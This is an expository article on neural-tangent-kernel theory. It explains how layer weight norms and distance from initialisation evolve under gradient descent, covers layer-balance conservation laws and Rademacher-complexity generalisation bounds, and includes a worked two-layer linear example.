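# Weight-norm growth under gradient descent in the neural-tangent regime, and the generalisation guarantees it gives

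## What are weight norms, the kernel regime and the size of a function class?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, and training changes those weights step by step until the function fits a set of examples. In the kernel regime, also called the neural-tangent or lazy regime, the network is very wide and each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Theorists can then calculate how much the weights grow and how far they move, which they can't do for networks in general. The distance the weights move limits which functions training can return, and this limit can yield a guarantee about errors on new data.

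### Networks, losses and gradient descent

The input $x$ to a layered network is a list of $d$ numbers. The network multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and so on through $L$ matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$. The entries at each intermediate stage are the neurons of a hidden layer, and the width $m$ is the number of neurons in that layer. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. We write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $f(x;\theta)$ for the output, which here is a single number.

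The convention below comes from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the paper that started this line of theory. Every weight starts as an independent draw from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1), and each layer divides by the square root of the number of its inputs:

$$h_1 = \frac{W_1 x}{\sqrt d},\qquad h_{l+1} = \frac{W_{l+1}\,\sigma(h_l)}{\sqrt m},\qquad f(x;\theta) = h_L .$$

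Jacot and colleagues also add constants called biases, which this formula leaves out. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, which means that multiplying the weights of any one layer by a number $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c$.

The training set has $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $f_i$ is the output on $x_i$. A loss puts a number on how badly the outputs fit. The squared loss is

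$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (f_i-y_i)^2 ,$$

and for two classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$ the logistic loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i f_i}\right).$$

The squared loss reaches zero when every output equals its label, and overshooting raises it again. The logistic loss keeps falling as $y_i f_i$ grows but never reaches zero, so once a network can separate the two classes, no finite weights minimise this loss. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) describe how training on the multi-class version with hard labels therefore makes the outputs diverge and the weights eventually leave the kernel regime, unless something such as a penalty on weight movement prevents this.

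Gradient descent lowers the loss $\mathcal L$ by repeated small moves downhill,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \mathcal L(\theta_t).$$

The step sizes $\eta_0,\eta_1,\dots$ are called learning rates, and their sequence is the learning-rate schedule. Their sum over the first $T$ steps is the effective training time $S_T$. Ten steps at rate 0.1 and a hundred at rate 0.01 both give $S_T=1$, and if the steps are small enough, both runs end with nearly the same weights. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow, and $S_T$ becomes elapsed time $t$.

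### Norm and distance

The squared norm of a layer, $\|W\|_F^2$, is the sum of the squares of its weights. Each weight starts as a standard Gaussian, whose square averages 1, so the initial sum is close to the number of weights. For an $m$-by-$m$ layer, it is near $m^2$, with random fluctuations of about $\sqrt2\,m$. At width 1,000, that is a million, give or take 1,400.

The distance from initialisation is $\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|$, the Euclidean length of the difference between the current weights and the starting weights over all trained layers. It starts at zero. For a single layer, expanding the square connects the two quantities:

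$$\|W_t\|_F^2-\|W_0\|_F^2 \;=\; 2\langle W_0,\,W_t-W_0\rangle \;+\; \|W_t-W_0\|_F^2 .$$

The first term on the right can have either sign, so the norm is a poor measure of how far the weights have moved. Flipping the sign of every weight leaves the squared norm unchanged but moves the layer a distance of about $2m$. A layer of width 1,000 that moves by 10 can change its squared norm by at most about 20,100, or 2 per cent, so a plot of the norm could look flat while the network went from random outputs to a perfect fit.

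Wide networks do move this little. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that under the squared loss, with a small enough learning rate, the distance from initialisation stays bounded as the width grows. They also trained ReLU networks of various widths, each with three hidden layers, on 128 images of handwritten digits for $2^{17}$ (about 131,000) steps, and compared each layer's movement with its initial length. The last column below shows the trend they found.

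| Layer | Squared norm at the start | Movement divided by initial length |
|---|---|---|
| Input ($m\times d$) | about $md$ | falls like $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Hidden ($m\times m$) | about $m^2$ | falls like $1/m$ |
| Output ($1\times m$) | about $m$ | falls like $1/\sqrt m$ |

A hidden layer has initial length $m$, so a relative movement of order $1/m$ is an absolute movement of order $1$. Multiplying initial length by relative movement also gives order $1$ for the other two rows.

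These numbers depend on the scaling convention. Much of the literature, and most software, puts the scaling into the starting weights (variance $1/m$) and drops the division by $\sqrt m$. The squared norm of a hidden layer then starts near $m$, and the distance the layer moves shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes this distance as tending to zero in that setting. The relative movement of a hidden layer is of order $1/m$ under both conventions.

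### The neural tangent kernel

How can weights that barely move change the output enough to fit the data? Grosse (2021), in *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization*, a set of lecture slides, works out the effect of a single step. Under the squared loss, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n (f_j-y_j)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j;\theta).$$

To first order (the first term of a Taylor expansion), the output at any input $x$ changes by the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$:

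$$\Delta f(x) \approx \langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\Delta\theta\rangle = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n k(x,x_j)\,(f_j-y_j),$$

$$k(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\rangle .$$

The function $k$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If $k(x,x_j)$ is large and positive, a step that raises the output on $x_j$ also raises the output on $x$. If it is zero, the step does not change the output on $x$. The kernel matrix $K$ is the $n$-by-$n$ matrix of the kernel's values on pairs of training inputs, and a step changes the outputs on those inputs by $\Delta f\approx-\frac{\eta}{n}K(f-y)$.

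For a real network this is an approximation, because the output is a curved function of the weights and because $K$ changes as the weights do. Both complications vanish if one replaces the network by its first-order expansion around the starting weights,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

This is the linearised model. It is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in the input $x$. Its kernel never changes, and under gradient flow its errors on the training set have an exact formula:

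$$f(t)-y = e^{-tK/n}\,\bigl(f(0)-y\bigr).$$

The part of the error that lies along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays like $e^{-\lambda t/n}$. Suppose two training inputs have $k(x_1,x_1)=k(x_2,x_2)=1$ and $k(x_1,x_2)=0.9$, so they are nearly identical under the kernel. The eigenvalues are then 1.9 and 0.1. If the two inputs have the same label, the error lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.9 and decays quickly. If they have opposite labels, it lies along the other eigenvector and decays nineteen times more slowly.

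When $K$ is invertible, gradient flow eventually fits the labels exactly. Many weight settings fit them exactly, and Zhang and colleagues show that the linearised model reaches the one nearest to initialisation. If the outputs start at zero, the resulting function is given by the standard kernel regression formula, $f(x)=k(x,X)K^{-1}y$, where $k(x,X)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the $n$ training inputs.

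The logistic loss has no such endpoint, and a different quantity, the NTK margin $\gamma$, describes how hard the data are. It is the largest number for which some unit vector $v$ in weight space satisfies $y_i\langle\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_0),v\rangle\ge\gamma$ at every training point. If the outputs start at zero, moving the weights of the linearised model a distance $B/\gamma$ along $v$ makes every $y_i f_i$ at least $B$, so a larger margin means a shorter move is enough.

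Jacot and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide networks resemble this fixed-kernel picture. As the hidden widths go to infinity, the random NTK at initialisation converges to a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. The NTK then stays at that limit over any fixed period of training with the squared loss. Their proof takes the widths to infinity one layer after another and assumes a smooth nonlinearity, which strictly excludes the ReLU, though they did not think the smoothness was essential. Lee and colleagues let all the widths grow together and showed that the gap between the outputs of the network and those of its linearised model shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training.

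### What the factor of one over the square root of the width does

A network with one hidden layer shows where this behaviour comes from. Let the inputs have unit length, and let

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, the signs $a_r=\pm1$ are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the vectors $w_r$, which start as standard Gaussians. At the start the sum has $m$ terms of random sign. They mostly cancel and leave something of size $\sqrt m$, so after the division the output is of order one.

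The gradient with respect to one $w_r$ has length at most $1/\sqrt m$, so training moves each $w_r$ by roughly that amount. After the division by $\sqrt m$, this changes its contribution to the output by about $1/m$. Gradient descent chooses the direction of every move so that these changes add up rather than cancel, and together the $m$ changes alter the output by an amount of order one. The total distance moved is $\sqrt{m\times(1/\sqrt m)^2}$, which is also of order one.

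The kernel of this network is

$$k(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\times(\text{the fraction of neurons active on both } x \text{ and } x'),$$

where "active" means that $w_r\cdot x$ is positive. The fraction is an average over $m$ independent random neurons, so by the law of large numbers it settles at $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two inputs. That is the deterministic limit, in the simplest case. The kernel can change only when neurons switch on or off. Since $w_r\cdot x$ is typically of size one and moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, only a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$ of the neurons are close enough to zero to switch.

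The kernel regime results from how the output is scaled, not from width as such. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any smooth model enters this regime if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large number $\alpha$. The weights then need to move only about $1/\alpha$ to fit the labels, and the gradients hardly change over so short a distance. As the width $m$ grows, dividing the output by $\sqrt m$ instead of $m$ has the same effect.

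If the network's output is divided by $m$ and the learning rates are scaled to match, each neuron must move a distance that does not vanish with width, and the kernel changes during training. Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, within a broad family of width scalings, every stable scaling that lets the function change has either a fixed-kernel limit or a limit in which the hidden layers learn new features, but not both.

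The kernel regime is a special case of deep learning that theorists like because they can solve it. Practical networks, unlike those in the kernel regime, learn features. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that linearised models often overestimate how much data a network needs.

### Starting from zero output

The formulas above are simplest when the network's output is zero before training, and a randomly initialised network does not oblige. Its starting output is a random function of order one, however wide it is. The usual remedy is paired initialisation, which appears in the literature as mirrored or antisymmetric initialisation and as the "difference trick". Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, define it with two copies of one network $g$:

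$$f(x;\theta)=\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\,g(x;\theta_1)-\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\,g(x;\theta_2),\qquad \theta_1=\theta_2\ \text{at the start}.$$

The copies cancel at every input, so $f$ starts at exactly zero. Their gradients do not cancel, and each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the NTK of $f$ equals that of $g$. In the one-hidden-layer network above, this means adding a second neuron for each existing one, with the same $w_r$ and the opposite sign $a_r$. This doubles both the size of the network and its starting squared norm.

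The trick simplifies the algebra and also removes a source of test error. Zhang and colleagues showed that in the linearised model, training corrects for the random starting function at the $n$ training points but leaves a residue elsewhere. This residue equals the error in reconstructing the starting function from its values at those points, and on average it adds to the test error. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, computed how slowly the residue shrinks as $n$ grows. For inputs of dimension $d$, the test error of a wide network with the ordinary random start can fall no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, even if the function to learn is very smooth. With $d=100$, a thousand times more data reduces this lower bound by about 18 per cent.

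Practitioners rarely use paired initialisation, and their networks perform well on inputs of far higher dimension than 100. Chen and colleagues therefore read their result both as a point in favour of paired initialisation and as a sign that NTK theory may not explain why real networks perform so well. The second reading seems more important. For the theory of the kernel regime, paired initialisation is convenient and harmless, and most of the cleaner theorems assume it or something close to it.

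### From training error to test error

Training error is the average error on the $n$ training examples, and test error is the average error on fresh examples from the same source. For a function chosen before seeing the data, the two typically differ by order $1/\sqrt n$, because the training error is an average of $n$ independent terms.

Training picks the function after seeing the data, so the argument no longer holds. With ten examples labelled $\pm1$ and 1,024 functions that each guess at random, on average one function will get all ten labels right by luck. That function has zero training error but a test error of one half.

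The standard way around this difficulty is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error for every function in a fixed class at once. The function class is the set of all functions that training could return under some stated limit, so the bound covers whichever one it does return. How tight the bound is depends on the size of the class, measured in a way that relates to the kind of luck just described.

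Rademacher complexity measures exactly that. Replace the labels by coin flips $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$, find the function in the class $\mathcal F$ that correlates best with them, and average over all the flips:

$$\mathcal R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\left[\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i f(x_i)\right].$$

If the class contains a single function, its correlation with the coin flips is positive for some sequences of flips and negative for others, and the average is zero. If the class contains a function for every possible labelling of the $n$ points, one of them always matches the flips perfectly, and the complexity is 1. Most useful classes lie in between. For example, if the class contains two functions, "always $+1$" and "always $-1$", one of them matches whichever face of the coin came up more often. This gives a complexity of about 0.08 for $n=100$, which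 falls like $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample grows.

A classical theorem links complexity to test error. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) states it in its usual form, which is that with high probability the test error is at most the training error plus twice the complexity. The full statement has a further term of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the factor of two depends on how one applies the loss. For the single function, the theorem reduces to the ordinary law of large numbers. For the class that fits every labelling, the bound is the training error plus two, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed one.

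Large neural networks fall into the empty case if the class is everything the network can represent. In the experiments in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), many standard networks fitted completely random labels with no training errors, so the complexity of the full class is close to 1. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that the average over coin flips requires solving $2^n$ separate training problems, one for each pattern of signs. Computing the complexity directly is therefore impractical even for a better-chosen class, and theorists have to bound it with a formula instead.

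A generalisation guarantee therefore needs a function class that is much smaller than everything the network can represent but still contains whatever gradient descent returns. One such class is the set of functions whose weights lie within a distance $D$ of the initialisation $\theta_0$. In the linearised model, the complexity of this class is proportional to $D$ and need not depend on the width. Bounding the norm of the weights instead would work much worse, because a ball around zero that contains the starting weights of a hidden layer must have a radius of about $m$, which grows with the width even if training doesn't move the weights. The loss and the learning-rate schedule determine how far the weights move, and that distance determines the function class. The complexity of the class, added to the training error, then bounds the test error.

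## How does a gradient step change the squared norm of a layer?

One step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ replaces the weight matrix $W$ of a layer by $W-\eta G$, where $G=\nabla_W\mathcal L$ is that layer's gradient. Expanding the square gives

$$\|W-\eta G\|_F^2=\|W\|_F^2-2\eta\,\langle W,G\rangle+\eta^2\,\|G\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\langle W,G\rangle$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. This identity is exact for every network, loss and learning rate.

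The squared gradient norm can only add to the layer's norm, but it carries a factor of $\eta^2$. If one halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps, the total contribution of the inner product stays about the same, while that of the squared gradient norm falls by half. Under gradient flow only the inner product remains:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W\|_F^2=-2\,\langle W,G\rangle .$$

The inner product $\langle W,G\rangle$ is the rate at which the loss changes when one scales up the whole layer. If scaling $W$ up slightly would lower the loss, $\langle W,G\rangle$ is negative and gradient flow makes the layer's norm grow. For a homogeneous network this quantity depends only on the outputs and the labels, whereas for a general network it depends on all the weights in a complicated way.

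### Euler's identity

Multiply layer $l$ of a homogeneous network by a number $c>0$ and leave the other layers alone. By definition the output becomes $c\,f(x;\theta)$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives Euler's identity:

$$\langle W_l,\nabla_{W_l}f(x;\theta)\rangle=f(x;\theta).$$

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use the identity for the whole network. Scaling all $L$ layers by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, so the inner product of all the weights with the gradient of the output with respect to them is $L\,f(x;\theta)$.

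The identity holds even though the ReLU has no derivative at zero. It relies on $z\,\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)$, and at $z=0$ both sides are zero whatever value we choose for $\sigma'(0)$.

Now write the loss as an average over the data, $\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_i\ell(f_i,y_i)$, and let $\ell'(f_i)$ be the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to the output. By the chain rule, the gradient for layer $l$ is the average of $\ell'(f_i)\,\nabla_{W_l}f_i$. Taking the inner product with $W_l$ and applying Euler's identity to each term gives

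$$\langle W_l,G_l\rangle=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell'(f_i)\,f_i .$$

The layer index $l$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the inner product is the same for every layer, regardless of its size. The divisions by $\sqrt m$ do not change the formula, because a network divided by a constant is still homogeneous.

### Layer balance

Under gradient flow, every layer of a homogeneous network therefore gains squared norm at the same speed,

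$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_l\|_F^2=-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell'(f_i)\,f_i ,$$

and the difference between the squared norms of any two layers never changes. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for any differentiable loss, and for convolutional layers as well as fully connected ones. They also proved something finer. At each hidden neuron of a fully connected network, the squared length of the incoming weights minus the squared length of the outgoing weights stays constant. Adding this up over the neurons of a layer gives the statement about layers.

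*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives a short proof of the balance. Multiplying one layer by $e^s$ and the next by $e^{-s}$ leaves the output unchanged because the two factors cancel, so the loss does not depend on $s$. Its derivative at $s=0$, which is $\langle W_l,G_l\rangle-\langle W_{l+1},G_{l+1}\rangle$, is therefore zero. Rescaling the weights into and out of a single neuron gives the finer result in the same way.

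Du and colleagues found that when two consecutive layers have no nonlinearity between them, gradient flow preserves a whole matrix, $W_lW_l^\top-W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$, whose diagonal contains the neuron differences. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any quantity that gradient flow preserves on every data set is locally a function of the neuron differences, except in degenerate cases where two neurons switch on along the same boundary. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré proved this in earlier work and restate it in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025).

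Layers whose squared norms grow by equal amounts can still have different norms. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network from small weights, with initial squared norms of about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 small steps, the squared norms were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. Each layer had gained about 45, which brought the ratios close to 1, but the difference between the input and middle layers changed only from about 9 to 9.9.

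In the kernel regime, by contrast, a hidden layer of width 1,000 starts with about a thousand times the squared norm of the output layer, and that ratio hardly changes if each squared norm grows by 0.5. The balance law holds in both cases, but the layers' squared norms become similar only if they grow by much more than their initial values.

The law also assumes that all layers use the same learning rate. If one layer's learning rate is twice another's, its squared norm grows twice as fast. Other optimisers may have no such law. Marcotte and colleagues ran numerical tests on two-layer linear networks with a simplified version of Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight separately. They found no preserved quantity except when every dimension was one.

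### What biases, smooth activations and finite steps break

In a network with one hidden layer and biases, $f(x)=w_2\cdot\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, scaling $w_2$ scales only $f-b_2$, so Euler's identity for the output layer becomes $\langle w_2,\nabla_{w_2}f\rangle=f-b_2$. The growth of $\|w_2\|^2$ then depends on $b_2$ as well as on the outputs and labels.

The balance between layers still holds with hidden biases if they are counted as incoming weights. Multiplying both $W_1$ and $b_1$ by $e^s$ and $w_2$ by $e^{-s}$ does not change the output, so gradient flow preserves $\|W_1\|_F^2+\|b_1\|^2-\|w_2\|^2$.

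One can also repair the growth formula by weighting the parameters unequally. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network quasi-homogeneous if scaling different parameters at different rates scales the output. For the network above, multiply $b_2$ by $c$ and everything else by $\sqrt c$, and the output is multiplied by $c$. The weighted norm

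$$\tfrac12\left(\|W_1\|_F^2+\|b_1\|^2+\|w_2\|^2\right)+b_2^2$$

then grows at exactly the speed that each layer has in a network without biases. Many networks with skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, are quasi-homogeneous too. For these, Marcotte and colleagues showed that the balance between the two layers inside a ReLU block survives. In the convolutional case they also proved that no such law links the last layer of one block to the first layer of the next.

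Smooth activations such as tanh disturb the gap between the squared norms of adjacent layers more than the ReLU does. Let $z$ be the input to a neuron. Scaling the layer after the neuron changes the signal in proportion to $\sigma(z)$, and scaling the layer before it changes the signal in proportion to $z\,\sigma'(z)$. These are equal for the ReLU but not for tanh. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, call the difference $z\,\sigma'(z)-\sigma(z)$ the homogeneity defect. They derive an exact formula for how fast the gap changes under any differentiable loss, as an average over the data in which the defect at each neuron is multiplied by how strongly the loss depends on that neuron's output.

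For tanh the defect is about $-\tfrac23z^3$ near zero. Its size grows from less than 1 per cent of $\sigma(z)$ at $z=0.1$ to 45 per cent at $z=1$. Rawal and DeWeese study networks that start with very small weights in some layers, so that $z$ stays small and the layers stay nearly balanced until the network begins to learn.

That approximation doesn't hold in the kernel regime, where $z$ is typically of order one. Take a one-hidden-layer tanh network with output weights $a_j$. The growth of the output layer still depends on the output $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\sigma(z_j)$, because the output is linear in the last layer whatever the activation. The growth of the hidden layer depends instead on $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_jz_j\sigma'(z_j)$, a different random function of the same size. The squared norms of the two layers can therefore grow by quite different amounts, and increasing the width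 doesn't remove the difference.

**Finite steps.** With a positive learning rate, subtract the one-step identity for layer $l$ from the one for layer $l+1$. In a homogeneous network the inner products cancel, which leaves

$$\eta^2\left(\|G_{l+1}\|_F^2-\|G_l\|_F^2\right)$$

as the change in the gap, as Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, points out. For small steps on a smooth loss, a standard argument bounds the total. Each step lowers the loss by at least $\frac\eta2$ times the squared length of the full gradient, and the loss cannot fall by more than its starting value $\mathcal L_0$. The changes in the gap over an entire run therefore add up to at most $2\eta\mathcal L_0$. With a starting loss of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, that is 0.01.

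In experiments on small networks, Medeiros found that the total drift grows roughly like $\eta^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between about 1.1 and 1.6 depending on the architecture, loss and width. An exponent between 1 and 2 makes sense for a fixed number of steps. The drift is proportional to $\eta$ if training has converged, because only about $1/\eta$ steps contribute, and to $\eta^2$ if training has barely begun, because every step contributes about equally.

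Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a random subset of the data, breaks the balance more persistently because its gradients need not shrink to zero. Marcotte and colleagues proved that the expected drift is at most a constant times the sum of the squared learning rates if the gradients stay bounded on average. At a constant learning rate, this bound grows with the number of steps. In practice the drift seems milder. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) reports that the error grew with the learning rate but stayed bounded in tests on attention layers and other modern components, trained on a large image data set at three learning rates.

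The exact balance is therefore a good approximation for ReLU networks trained with small steps in the kernel regime, but not for tanh networks, however small the steps.

### When does the norm grow?

The growth formula needs only the derivative of the loss. For the squared loss $\ell'(f_i)=f_i-y_i$, and each layer's squared norm changes at the speed

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i\,(y_i-f_i).$$

A data point increases the norm while the network's output on it lies between zero and its label, and decreases the norm if the output overshoots the label or has the wrong sign. Once the network fits every label, the norms stop changing.

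The product $f_i(y_i-f_i)$ is largest when the output is halfway to the label, where it equals $y_i^2/4$. With labels of $\pm1$, a layer's squared norm therefore grows by at most $\tfrac12$ per unit of training time. If the network starts from zero output, the squared norm doesn't grow at first, grows fastest in the middle of training, and levels off as the network fits the data. With an ordinary random start, the norm can shrink at first because some outputs overshoot their labels or have the wrong sign.

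For the logistic loss, let $q_i=y_if_i$, which is positive exactly when the network classifies point $i$ correctly. The derivative of the loss is $-y_i/(1+e^{q_i})$, and the speed becomes

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{q_i}{1+e^{q_i}} .$$

Every correctly classified point now increases the norm, however large its output. The table shows how fast the norm changes for a single data point with label 1.

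| Output $f$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $0.5$ | $1$ | $2$ | $5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | $-4$ | $0$ | $0.5$ | $0$ | $-4$ | $-40$ |
| Logistic loss | $-1.46$ | $0$ | $0.38$ | $0.54$ | $0.48$ | $0.07$ |

Under the logistic loss, a correctly classified point can contribute at most 0.56 to the growth, so a misclassified point with $q=-1$ cancels the contributions of at least two correctly classified points. The norm can therefore shrink while the network still makes mistakes.

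Once every training point is classified correctly, a layer's squared norm can't shrink under gradient flow. Lyu and Li use a loss threshold to mark that moment. A misclassified point has a logistic loss of at least $\ln2$, so once the losses summed over all the data fall below $\ln2$, every point must be classified correctly. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so the points stay correctly classified and every layer's squared norm keeps growing. The growth slows as the outputs get larger, but it never stops. For a single point at $f=10$, the rate is about 0.0009.

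### A two-layer linear example

The smallest example that shows all this has two layers and no nonlinearity:

$$f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_jw_j ,$$

with one data point whose input and label are both 1, so that the loss is $\frac12(f-1)^2$. Let $m=10{,}000$. Suppose that each layer starts with a squared norm of exactly 10,000 and that the output starts at zero. One way to arrange this is to make every weight $+1$ or $-1$, with $a_j=w_j$ for half of the neurons and $a_j=-w_j$ for the other half.

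Gradient flow moves each layer in the direction of the other:

$$\dot a_j=\frac{1-f}{\sqrt m}\,w_j,\qquad \dot w_j=\frac{1-f}{\sqrt m}\,a_j .$$

Adding and subtracting these equations separates them. The sum $a_j+w_j$ grows at the relative rate $(1-f)/\sqrt m$, and the difference $a_j-w_j$ shrinks at the same relative rate. Let $s$ be the integral of that rate over the training so far. Then

$$a_j+w_j=e^{s}\,(a_j+w_j)_0,\qquad a_j-w_j=e^{-s}\,(a_j-w_j)_0 ,$$

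where the subscript 0 marks starting values. The product of these two quantities is $a_j^2-w_j^2$, and the exponentials cancel in it, so each neuron keeps its balance just as Du and colleagues proved.

Everything else follows from $s$. Since $a_jw_j$ is a quarter of $(a_j+w_j)^2-(a_j-w_j)^2$, and both sums of squares start at $2m$, the output is

$$f=\frac{1}{4\sqrt m}\left(2m\,e^{2s}-2m\,e^{-2s}\right)=\sqrt m\,\sinh(2s).$$

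In the same way, the squared norm of each layer is

$$\|a\|^2=\|w\|^2=m\cosh(2s)=\sqrt{m^2+m f^2}\approx m+\frac{f^2}{2}.$$

Training ends at $f=1$, where $\sinh(2s)=0.01$ and $s$ is almost exactly 0.005. Each layer then has a squared norm of 10,000.49999, a gain of 0.5 to leading order.

The growth formula gives the same number. The output follows $f\approx1-e^{-2t}$, because the kernel is $(\|a\|^2+\|w\|^2)/m$, which starts at 2. Each layer gains squared norm at the speed $2f(1-f)$, and the total is

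$$\int_0^\infty 2\,(1-e^{-2t})\,e^{-2t}\,dt=1-\frac12=\frac12 .$$

To find the distance moved, solve for the weights themselves. For layer $a$ the result is $a=\cosh(s)\,a_0+\sinh(s)\,w_0$, so the layer moves by

$$a-a_0=\sinh(s)\,w_0+(\cosh(s)-1)\,a_0\approx s\,w_0+\frac{s^2}{2}\,a_0 .$$

The change in layer $a$ has a part along $w_0$ of length $0.005\times100=0.5$ and a part along $a_0$ of length 0.00125, which is negligible. Layer $a$ therefore moves a squared distance of 0.25. Layer $w$ moves equally far, so together they move a squared distance of 0.5.

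The linearised model keeps the gradients fixed at their starting values, so layer $a$ can move only along $w_0$ and layer $w$ only along $a_0$. Its output also reaches 1 at $s=0.005$.

| At the end of training | Network | Linearised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in squared norm, each layer | 0.49999 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance moved, both layers together | 0.49999 | 0.5 |

The linearised model gives the correct distance moved but only half of the gain in squared norm. The change in a layer's squared norm is the squared distance it moved plus twice the inner product of its starting weights with its movement. In the linearised model this inner product is zero, because $a_0\cdot w_0=0$ when the output starts at zero, so the gain is only the squared distance, 0.25.

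The other half of the gain comes from the second-order movement along $a_0$, which is too small to affect the distance. Its length is 0.00125, but the starting weights have length 100 and point in the same direction, so it adds $2\times100\times0.00125=0.25$ to the squared norm.

The second-order change comes from compounding in the individual weights. With starting weights of $\pm1$, half of the neurons grow and the other half shrink. In the linearised model, the weights end with sizes 1.005 and 0.995. In the real network, the changes compound, so the sizes are $e^{0.005}$ and $e^{-0.005}$, or about 1.0050125 and 0.9950125. Every weight is therefore larger by about 0.0000125 than the linearised model predicts. This adds about 0.000025 to the square of each weight, and so about 0.25 to the squared norm of a layer with 10,000 such weights.

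The shortfall grows with depth. In a linearised model that starts from zero output, the inner products of the $L$ layers' weights with their fixed gradients add up to the output $f$, whereas in a homogeneous network each layer's inner product equals $f$. If the two models' outputs agree during training, the linearised model therefore accounts for only $1/L$ of the total gain in squared norm.

The example is still in the kernel regime, since its kernel rises only from 2 to about 2.0001. This agrees with *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020), which found that at small learning rates the kernel of a wide two-layer linear network changes by an amount of order one over the width. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) and *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) solve essentially the same model with finite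 steps. In the notation used here, each step multiplies the imbalance $a_j^2-w_j^2$ by $1-\eta^2(1-f)^2/m$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step shrinks the imbalance by one part in a million, and the effect matters only for much larger steps.

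## How far do the weights move under the squared loss?

When gradient descent fits a wide network with zero initial output to the labels under the squared loss, the weights move a distance of about $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix at initialisation and $y$ is the vector of labels. This formula comes from the linearised model, so it is useful only if the network's weights stay close enough to their initial values for that model to remain accurate.

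### Why the weights stay near initialisation

Much later work builds on a proof by Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They studied the one-hidden-layer ReLU network described earlier, training only the vectors $w_r$. Like most authors in this literature, they left the factor $1/n$ out of the loss, which makes gradient flow $n$ times faster but doesn't change its path. The formulas below keep the factor.

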